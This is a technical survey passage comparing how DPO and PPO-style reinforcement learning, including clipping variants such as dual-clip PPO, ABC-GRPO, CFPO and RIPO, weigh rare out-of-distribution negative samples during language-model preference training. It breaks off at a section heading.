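# Reward-Model-Free and Reward-Model-Based Alignment: How Each Responds to Out-of-Distribution Negative Samples

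## The two ways of training on preferences, and what an out-of-distribution negative is

Preference alignment trains a language model on judgements, made by people or by other models, about which responses are better. It usually follows pre-training on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. Developers do it in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), to make high-scoring responses more likely. In direct preference methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, they skip the reward model and train the language model itself on pairs of better and worse responses. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*,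 call the two families reward-based and reward-free.

Both families raise the probability of some responses and lower the probability of others, which are called negative samples. The model writes some negative samples often and others almost never. An algorithm that learns from the model's own output will hardly ever train on one of these rare responses, while an algorithm that uses a fixed dataset can train on the same one at every pass.

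### Response probabilities and preference pairs

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Generation draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

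where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for this, which Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, lay out: the text so far is the state, the choice of the next token is the action, and the model, as a probability distribution over actions, is the policy. Because the factors multiply, the numbers get very small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so researchers work with log-probabilities, which add up token by token.

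A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks what to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, the other advises avoiding Paris for the countryside, and the annotator picks the first. The chosen response is usually written $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$.

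To get from such labels to something a computer can optimise, both families assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

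When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this property.

### The shared objective

The standard goal is a high average reward without too much drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training:

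$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

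This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For any one prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes out every intermediate line.

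Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of roughly 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With $\beta=0.1$, it puts more than 99.9% on the third. In both cases the optimal policy rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a response the reference model cannot produce stays at zero. An unlikely bad response therefore has little effect on the objective. If the reference model would produce it once in a billion samples, halving its probability barely changes the expected reward, unless its reward is extremely low. Any large effect of such a response on training must come from how a method optimizes the objective.

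### DPO: solving for the reward

DPO runs the solution backwards. Write $\ell_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive when a policy $\pi$ makes the response more likely than the reference model does. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

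The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability written with nothing but policy and reference log-probabilities. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and asking it to make the observed labels as likely as possible, yields the DPO loss:

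$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Gradient descent then widens the margins by raising the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, giving less weight to pairs whose margin is already wide. The policy generates no text during training, and there is no separate reward model to train.

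Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality, because under mild assumptions every reward function corresponds to some policy in this way, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO and RLHF therefore aim at the same optimum, but Tajwar, Singh and colleagues point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that the methods would arrive at identical policies only with full data coverage and infinite computation. A real dataset has perhaps two responses per prompt out of an astronomical number of possible ones, and the DPO loss places no direct constraint on the rest.

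### PPO: scoring the policy's own samples

RLHF begins with the same pairs. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result to minimise $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$. This is the DPO loss with an explicit score $r_\phi$ in place of the log-ratio.

Training then runs in a loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The frozen reference model supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty. A value network, usually another copy of the language model, predicts the expected score at each token as a baseline for judging the actual score. PPO updates the policy on this batch, commonly for one to four gradient steps, and its clipping rule prevents further updates from tokens whose probability has already moved far enough. Lambert counts four models in all,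 compared with the two that DPO needs.

The update rests on an identity called the policy gradient. Let $R(x,y)$ be the score after the KL penalty. A sampled response is a discrete thing, and no derivative passes through the act of sampling. But $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

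(The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but that extra term averages to zero.) Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. The difference $A=R-b$ is the advantage, and the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

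Each sampled response contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability to the update. This raises the probability of responses that score above the baseline and lowers it for those that score below, so a decent response that scores 4 against a baseline of 5 is a negative sample. In DPO, the negative is whichever response lost its comparison, even if both were good. Tajwar and colleagues stress that both families make some responses less likely, so the presence of negative samples does not distinguish them.

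The two methods differ in how often a negative appears in training. The expectation in the policy gradient is over the policy's own output, so a response with probability one in a million appears about once in a million samples. DPO averages over a dataset, so a rejected response appears once per pass, however low its probability under the policy.

### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers use the phrase "out of distribution" for at least three different things, and arguments about PPO and DPO often slide between them.

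One kind of out-of-distribution negative is a rejected response that the current policy would almost never write. These arise easily in direct preference training because the rejected responses often come from a source other than the policy. For its off-policy runs on mathematics problems, *3D-Properties* (2024), a study of DPO's weaknesses, took the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and had Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model, write the rejected ones. More recently, according to Lambert, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 both took chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. But a different source does not guarantee a low probability under the policy, since a small model's fluent, slightly wrong answer may be fairly probable under a larger one.

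Out-of-distribution responses are hard to define precisely. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy when its probability under the reference model exceeds a small constant $\epsilon$. With a fixed $\epsilon$, any sufficiently long response fails that test, even one the model has just written, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a factor below one. A workable standard has to be relative. A response is out of distribution when its log-probability is far below that of the policy's own responses of similar length, or when it contains tokens to which the policy assigns almost no probability. The more common meaning of on-policy, that the current policy generated the response, needs no threshold.

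A negative that begins on-policy can also become improbable, and so out-of-distribution, during training. Guo and colleagues distinguish an initial shift, when another model wrote the dataset, from a gradual one, as the policy moves away from its starting point. DPO itself drives part of the gradual shift for rejected responses, because it lowers their probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this probability becomes very small late in DPO training, and that the side effects of pushing it down are stronger then.

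Xu and colleagues use the phrase differently, to mean responses that the preference data do not cover. The policy may often generate such a response even though nobody has compared it with another. In offline DPO, a response can hardly be both uncovered and negative. A rejected response is in the data by definition, however improbable it is. An uncovered response has no label, so it is never a negative, and its probability changes only as a by-product of updates to other responses. PPO, by contrast, can sample an uncovered response and lower its probability, but it does so based on a score from a reward model that is extrapolating.

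Finally, the prompts may be new. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. At the lower sampling temperature, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. This is evidence about generalisation to new inputs, but not about how either method handles a response it is meant to suppress. The rest of the subject concerns the other two meanings.

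### Three differences inside one comparison

Experiments that compare PPO with DPO usually change three things at once: whether the judgements come from a reward model, where the responses come from, and which loss turns the judgements into updates. If the PPO model behaves better around bad responses, any of the three could be the reason. Two newer methods help separate their effects.

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but has the current policy write the responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the policy generates several responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring become the chosen and rejected responses. Guo and colleagues instead prompt a large language model to pick the better of two samples, without a reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's style of update but replaces the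 value network with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Developers often run GRPO with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a known answer or a unit test. GRPO then needs no learned reward model, though it is still reinforcement learning.

| Method | Source of the judgement | Source of the responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in standard RLHF | Learned reward model | Current policy | Clipped policy gradient, value network as baseline |
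| Offline DPO | Labels fixed in advance | Fixed dataset, often from other models | DPO loss on pairs |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Learned reward model | Current policy | DPO loss on pairs |
| Online DPO with a language-model judge | Prompted language model | Current policy | DPO loss on pairs |
| GRPO with verifiable rewards | Automatic check | Current policy | Clipped policy gradient, group mean as baseline |

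PPO and offline DPO differ in every column, while online DPO with a reward model shares two of its three with PPO. Offline DPO can also involve a reward model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues built their offline pairs by having the starting model write responses and a reward model, or an answer checker for mathematics, rank them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, offline DPO won 53% of comparisons, online DPO 83% and GRPO 75%. All three were trained with the same reward model, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Using responses from the current model instead of the starting model made a larger difference than switching between the DPO and GRPO losses. Guo and colleagues also found online DPO well ahead of offline DPO, but their offline runs used human labels and their online runs used a language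 model's, so part of that gap may come from the difference in labels.

The table leaves out a difference in the use of the KL penalty. PPO for RLHF normally includes it, but many developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards now switch it off, as Lambert notes.

Published explanations disagree about why DPO tends to move probability toward responses outside its dataset. Xu and colleagues trace this to the narrow coverage of the preference data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes it partly to the loss, because the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily under DPO but stayed high under a modified loss, BDPO. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the loss may not be at fault, and that PPO does better because its regularisation keeps it near the reference model. The BDPO result is good evidence that the loss matters,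 since changing the loss stopped the decline. It does not rule out the regularisation explanation, because the effects of regularisation and sampling are hard to separate. PPO measures its KL penalty on responses the policy has just generated, including those the dataset does not cover, whereas DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses in its pairs.

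## How PPO's clipped ratio weighs a negative sample

PPO often takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the batch. PPO corrects for the difference with the importance ratio,

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it generated the batch. A ratio of 0.9 means that the token has become 10% less likely since then, and a ratio of 20 means that it has become twenty times as likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put this ratio into the objective that gives PPO its character:

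$$L=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. The PPO paper's suggested value, $\epsilon=0.2$, is still the usual default and gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

### The gradient weight in four cases

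A token's gradient weight is the factor that multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. Because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is fixed, $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. When the unclipped term $\rho A$ is the minimum, the gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the weight is $\rho A$. When the clipped term is the minimum and $\rho$ lies outside the clipping interval, that term is constant, so the weight is zero.

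Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that PPO's clipped objective simplifies to $\min(\rho A,\ A+\epsilon|A|)$, which has an upper bound but no lower bound. The four combinations of the sign of $A$ and the ratio are as follows.

| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 | $\min(\rho,1+\epsilon)\,A$ | $\rho A$ up to $1+\epsilon$, then zero |
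| Positive | Below 1 | $\rho A$ | $\rho A$, always smaller than $A$ |
| Negative | Below 1 | $\max(\rho,1-\epsilon)\,A$ | $\rho A$ down to $1-\epsilon$, then zero |
| Negative | Above 1 | $\rho A$ | $\rho A$, with no limit on its size |

PPO's objective uses the smaller of an unclipped and a clipped term. For a token with advantage −1 and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, both terms equal −0.9 at a ratio of 0.9, and the token gets a downward push of weight 0.9. At a ratio of 0.5, the unclipped term is −0.5 and the clipped term is −0.8. The minimum is −0.8, a constant, so there is no push. At a ratio of 20, the terms are −20 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −20, so the push has weight 20, twenty times the weight when the policy sampled the token and the ratio was 1.

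PPO thus stops pushing down a token once its probability has fallen by 20%, but nothing in the objective limits the push on a bad token that has become more likely. Even a token that has fallen by 20% can fall further. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but not the ratio itself. All tokens share the same network weights, so updates to other tokens can push a negative token's ratio well below 0.8. The limit also lasts for only one batch. When PPO draws a new batch, the current policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, every ratio returns to 1, and the token can lose another 20%. Ten such batches would reduce a probability of 0.5 to about 0.05.

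The standard GRPO loss also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a long failure gets less weight than one in a short failure. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a version of this effect in web-browsing agents, where the loss divides by the number of steps in an attempt. Failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, which weakened the gradient on failed tokens about 2.4-fold. Dividing by a constant instead left the success rate about the same and made the attempts shorter.

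### With fresh samples, the protection comes from sampling

At the first gradient step on a new batch, the policy is still $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. Clipping therefore has no effect when PPO takes a single step per batch. If PPO makes only small updates on unlikely negative samples in this setting, clipping can't be the reason.

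The reason is sampling. The policy gradient averages over the policy's own draws, so at any position the expected contribution, summed over the possible tokens $a$, is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,A(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a),$$

so a negative with probability $\pi$ contributes $\pi$ times its advantage. With an advantage of −1, a bad token of probability 0.1 has an expected weight of 0.1, and one of probability $10^{-6}$ has an expected weight of $10^{-6}$. The same holds for whole responses.

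This holds only on average. Sampling makes large updates on unlikely tokens rare, but when an unlikely response is sampled, its tokens get the full weight of their advantage, like any others.

On later steps, the token's chance of being in the batch is still $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but its weight is now $\rho A$, so its expected contribution is $\pi_{\text{old}}\,\rho\,A=\pi_\theta A$. A negative sample therefore still counts in proportion to its current probability, until that probability falls 20% below $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and clipping reduces its weight to zero.

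The ratio preserves this average but makes individual updates more uneven. Suppose a bad token had a probability of $10^{-6}$ at sampling and has since risen to $2\times10^{-5}$. Its expected weight is still tiny, but it now appears once in a million draws with a weight of 20. If the current policy had done the sampling, it would have appeared twenty times in a million with a weight of 1. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, express the problem as variance: without clipping, a token's contribution to the variance scales with $\pi_\theta^2/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which grows without bound as the old probability shrinks.

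### Why the push on a risen negative has no limit

The missing limit is deliberate. Schulman and colleagues chose the minimum so that the objective excludes a change in the ratio that would improve it and includes one that makes it worse. The objective gets worse when a bad token becomes more likely. Earlier steps on the same batch may have raised that token's probability by accident, because they raised similar tokens elsewhere and the weights are shared. The unclipped term lets later steps reverse the increase, and the correction is stronger when the increase is larger.

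Liu gives another argument for leaving negative samples unclipped at high ratios, based on noisy advantages. Suppose the same token in the same context has an advantage of +2 in half the samples and −1 in the other half. Its average advantage is positive, so its probability should rise. The expected objective increases with the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, the positive samples contribute no gradient and the negative ones still push the ratio down, so it settles at 1.2. If the negative samples were also clipped there, the objective would be flat above 1.2, and nothing would bring the ratio back down if it overshot.

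Schulman and colleagues tested the clipped objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. With $\epsilon=0.2$ it averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39. This is strong evidence for clipping in general, but they did not test a version that also limited how strongly the objective pushes down negative samples whose probability has risen, so the results don't show whether that limit would help.

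PPO does not clip high ratios when the advantage is negative, which becomes dangerous when the advantage is wrong. A correct step in a response that failed for some other reason can carry a negative advantage, and if later updates make that step more likely, PPO pushes it down harder the more its probability rises. The danger is greatest for tokens that were very unlikely when sampled, because only they can reach large ratios. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of 20 requires a probability of 5% or less at sampling. Such ratios are uncommon within a few steps on fresh data, but they become more common when the samples come from a much older policy.

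### Dual-clip PPO

That last situation led to the first widely used repair. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents at Tencent to play one-on-one matches of the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their system collected games from many versions of the policy at once, so the policy that had played a game could differ a good deal from the one in training. For negative advantages they added a second bound:

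$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big),\ cA\Big),\qquad c>1.$$

With the paper's setting of $c=3$, a token with advantage −1 and ratio 20 has an inner minimum of −20, which the outer maximum replaces with −3. Since −3 is a constant, the token gets no gradient. The gradient pushing a bad token down therefore grows with the ratio up to 3 and then drops to zero, so dual-clip PPO doesn't push down the bad tokens whose probability has risen most until the next batch. In that batch their ratios start again from 1, and the policy samples them more often than before.

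Tencent's agents won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but Ye and colleagues never trained one without the dual clip, so the wins are little evidence of the bound's own effect. Developers still adopted the dual clip. *ASPO Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization*, a post on another PPO variant, quotes the loss code of verl, a widely used framework for training language models by reinforcement learning, and that code includes the dual clip. (The code also caps the logarithm of the ratio at 20, which only limits ratios above about 485 million.) Bai and colleagues and Cai and colleagues use versions of the dual clip too. A run that its developers call PPO or GRPO may therefore have a bound where the original formula has none.

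### ABC-GRPO: a tighter cap on risen negatives

Liu and Chen (2026) argue in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* that leaving one side of the ratio unclipped is particularly harmful in GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. In their example, two responses share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last, yet the shared tokens get a positive advantage in one response and a negative advantage in the other. Correct steps in failed responses therefore routinely get a negative advantage.

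ABC-GRPO clips the ratio before multiplying it by the advantage and drops PPO's minimum. With all bounds at 0.2, a token with a negative advantage gets no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a positive advantage gets none once its ratio falls below 0.8. As in PPO, the gradient is also zero for a negative advantage with a ratio below 0.8 and for a positive advantage with a ratio above 1.2. For negative advantages, this is dual-clip PPO with $c=1.2$ instead of 3.

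Liu and Chen trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, making four passes over each batch. They compared ABC-GRPO with GRPO, DAPO (which raises the upper bound for positive advantages to 1.28) and GSPO (which computes one ratio for a whole response). They tested the models on 100 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. Avg@64 is the share of correct attempts, and Pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once, both averaged over three competitions.

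| Method | 1.7B, Avg@64 | 1.7B, Pass@64 | 4B, Avg@64 | 4B, Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.4 | 53.3 | 17.3 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | 17.5 | 49.7 | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| DAPO | 18.1 | 55.3 | 36.5 | 69.5 |
| GSPO | 19.0 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 63.9 |
| Dual-clip, $c=3$ | not run | not run | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| ABC-GRPO | 20.7 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |

GRPO raised both models' average accuracy but reduced the number of problems they could solve at all. ABC-GRPO avoided that loss, though its lead over DAPO on the 4B model was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). In an ablation on the 4B model, most of the gain came from the cap on negative samples. Capping the ratio only for negative samples whose probability had risen gave 37.7 and 67.2, while bounding it only for positive samples whose probability had fallen gave 32.6 and 61.9.

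Liu and Chen attribute the gain to rare, very large pushes. The average ratio in training was 1.0002 and only 0.215% of tokens exceeded 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because dual-clip PPO with $c=3$ removes every push from a ratio above 3 and did not improve Avg@64. If the gain is real, it must come mostly from the many negatives with ratios between 1.2 and 3. Raising the cap from 1.2 to just 1.3 lowered Avg@64 to 33.7, slightly below plain GRPO.

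The results may also be noisy, since each setting had a single training run. The 4B model scored 38.3 with the bound on fallen positives at 0.8, 30.6 with a looser bound of 0.7, and 37.7 with no bound. No obvious mechanism would make a loose bound so much worse than both a tight one and none. If single runs can differ by seven points by chance, a lead of 3.8 points over GRPO is suggestive at best. The significance tests don't resolve this, because they cover variation between test problems, not between training runs.

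Liu and Chen also claim that PPO with a value network is less exposed than GRPO, although its objective has the same open side. Each token has its own baseline, so a correct step in a failed response need not get a large negative advantage. This is plausible if the network's estimates are accurate, but none of their runs uses a value network. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics using full PPO, including a value network. In the 1.5B run, whose training curves they show, the policy still became almost deterministic, the symptom Liu and Chen blame on the open side. Such a collapse can have other causes, so the result doesn't refute their claim, but it does show that a value network is not enough to prevent the collapse. A direct test would train the same model with PPO and with GRPO, then count how often useful tokens have both a negative advantage and a ratio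 above 1.2.

### Clip bounds and entropy

A policy's entropy, $H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is the usual measure of how deterministic it has become. It is zero when the policy always picks the same token and grows as the probability spreads out. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, compared with no clipping, the ordinary clipping of negative samples at a ratio of 0.8 raises entropy, while the ordinary clipping of positive samples at 1.2 lowers it.

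The derivation uses rewards that are pure noise, so that any systematic change in entropy must come from the clipping. For one idealised update rule, the bound on negatives changes entropy by an amount proportional to

$$p\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a)\mid a\text{ has fallen below the bound}\big]-H\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the policy picks such a token. Rare tokens have a large $-\log\pi$. The bound therefore raises entropy when the tokens it spares are less likely than the policy's typical choice.

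Next-token distributions in language models are nearly always lopsided. Park and colleagues found that the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of the positions they examined before training, and at 86% late in training. If such a token rises from 0.99 to 0.992, its own ratio hardly changes, but the combined probability of all other tokens falls from 0.01 to 0.008, a ratio of 0.8. Small increases in the top token's probability therefore bring unlikely tokens to the lower bound, where the clip stops PPO from pushing them down further. This protects unlikely negatives in particular. The effect depends on the lopsided distribution. When training with random rewards started from randomly initialised weights, where the policy is close to uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

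Experiments have found an effect in the same direction. Under random rewards and the usual symmetric bounds, entropy fell because the bound on positives had the stronger influence. With real rewards, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times in each of three settings and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem. The model solved 53.5% of problems at least once with both bounds, 50.2% without the bound on negatives, and 58.5% without the bound on positives. The drop from removing the bound on negatives is smaller than the spread between runs in that setting (a standard deviation of 4.7), so the evidence for the effect on entropy is much stronger than the evidence for the effect on scores.

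This may explain ABC-GRPO's results more simply than rare, huge pushes do. A token's ratio can exceed 1.2 only if its old probability was below 0.83, so a cap at 1.2 never applies to the dominant tokens. The cap protects unlikely tokens from suppression, as the lower bound does, and should raise entropy for the same reason. In Liu and Chen's runs on the 4B model, entropy did settle higher with ABC-GRPO, at 0.39 compared with 0.036 for GRPO. With the cap at 3, entropy stayed at 0.032.

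### Replacing the clip

Some researchers have given up hard bounds altogether. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, take a quadratic penalty from *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), a method for simulated environments, and apply it to language models. The term for each token in their method, CFPO, is

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

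The penalty's gradient is zero at a ratio of 1, so CFPO and GRPO make the same update on fresh samples. Their updates differ sharply away from 1. For an advantage of −1 and $\epsilon=0.2$, differentiating CFPO's objective gives a downward weight of $\rho(5\rho-4)$.

| Ratio | PPO | Dual-clip, $c=3$ | ABC-GRPO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 upward |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
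| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1,920 |

When a negative sample's probability has fallen too far, CFPO pushes it back up, whereas PPO only stops pushing it down. When the probability has risen, CFPO pushes it down much harder than PPO does, with a force that grows with the square of the ratio. CFPO was still more stable than GRPO in experiments, although it should have been the least stable of the four methods if unlimited pushes on these risen negatives were enough to ruin training. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with up to 16 passes over each batch. GRPO generally became unstable at 8 passes and had collapsed in most configurations at 16. Starting from base models, CFPO broke down only at 16 passes, and only with the 1.5B and 7B models. These results don't fully rule out PPO's unclipped side as a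 cause of instability, because CFPO's penalty also keeps most ratios near 1, where extreme pushes don't arise.

CFPO also did well with a learned reward model, the setting closest to standard RLHF. Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B separately with CFPO and with RLOO, which uses clipping and takes the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. The model's score on IFEval, a test of exact instruction following, fell from 59.6 to 47.0 under RLOO but only to 55.6 under CFPO.

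Cai and colleagues keep a hard bound but let it depend on the token's old probability. Their reasoning is that the same ratio can stand for very different changes in the policy. Moving one token to a ratio of $\rho$ adds about $\tfrac12\pi_{\text{old}}(\rho-1)^2$ to the KL divergence between the old and new policies. At a ratio of 1.2 that is 0.016 for a token of probability 0.8 and 0.0002 for a token of probability 0.01. Their method, RIPO, gives each token the same allowance by clipping only when

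$$|\rho-1|>\sqrt{\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

with $\delta=0.05$ in most runs. For a negative with an old probability of 0.8, the lower bound is 0.75, close to PPO's. For one with an old probability below 0.05, the formula puts the lower bound below zero, where no ratio can reach it. PPO's protection for unlikely negatives then disappears, and RIPO can push such a token down for as long as the batch lasts. The actual runs were less extreme, since Cai and colleagues also clamped the ratios to between 0.5 and 10.

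According to Park and colleagues' analysis, a looser bound on unlikely negatives should lower entropy. But RIPO also loosens the bound on unlikely positives, and the net result was that entropy settled at a moderate level, while GRPO's fell to almost zero. Across seven mathematics competitions, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 38.5% with RIPO, 30.6% with DAPO and 28.5% with GRPO. The balance between the two sides mattered a great deal. When Cai and colleagues allowed much larger increases than decreases in token probabilities, entropy exploded, and the score on one competition, AIME 2024, fell from 43.8% to below 30%.

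## How direct preference losses weigh a negative sample

PPO rarely trains on an unlikely negative because the policy rarely samples it. DPO takes its responses from a dataset, so the effect of such a negative depends on the weight that the loss gives it. Write $m$ for a pair's margin, which is $\beta$ times the gap between the log-ratios $\ell_{\pi_\theta}$ of its two responses, so that the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$, and a step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

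$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The chosen and rejected responses get the same gradient weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, with opposite signs. This weight always lies between 0 and $\beta$. It is $\beta/2$ when the margin is zero, approaches $\beta$ as the margin increasingly favors the rejected response, and approaches zero as it increasingly favors the chosen one. PPO has no such limit on how strongly it pushes down a negative whose probability has risen. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

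The margin compares each response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. If both models give a rejected response the same probability, its log-ratio is zero, whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.000001. DPO's weight therefore doesn't depend on the absolute probability that the policy writes the rejected response.

### A likely and an unlikely negative, side by side

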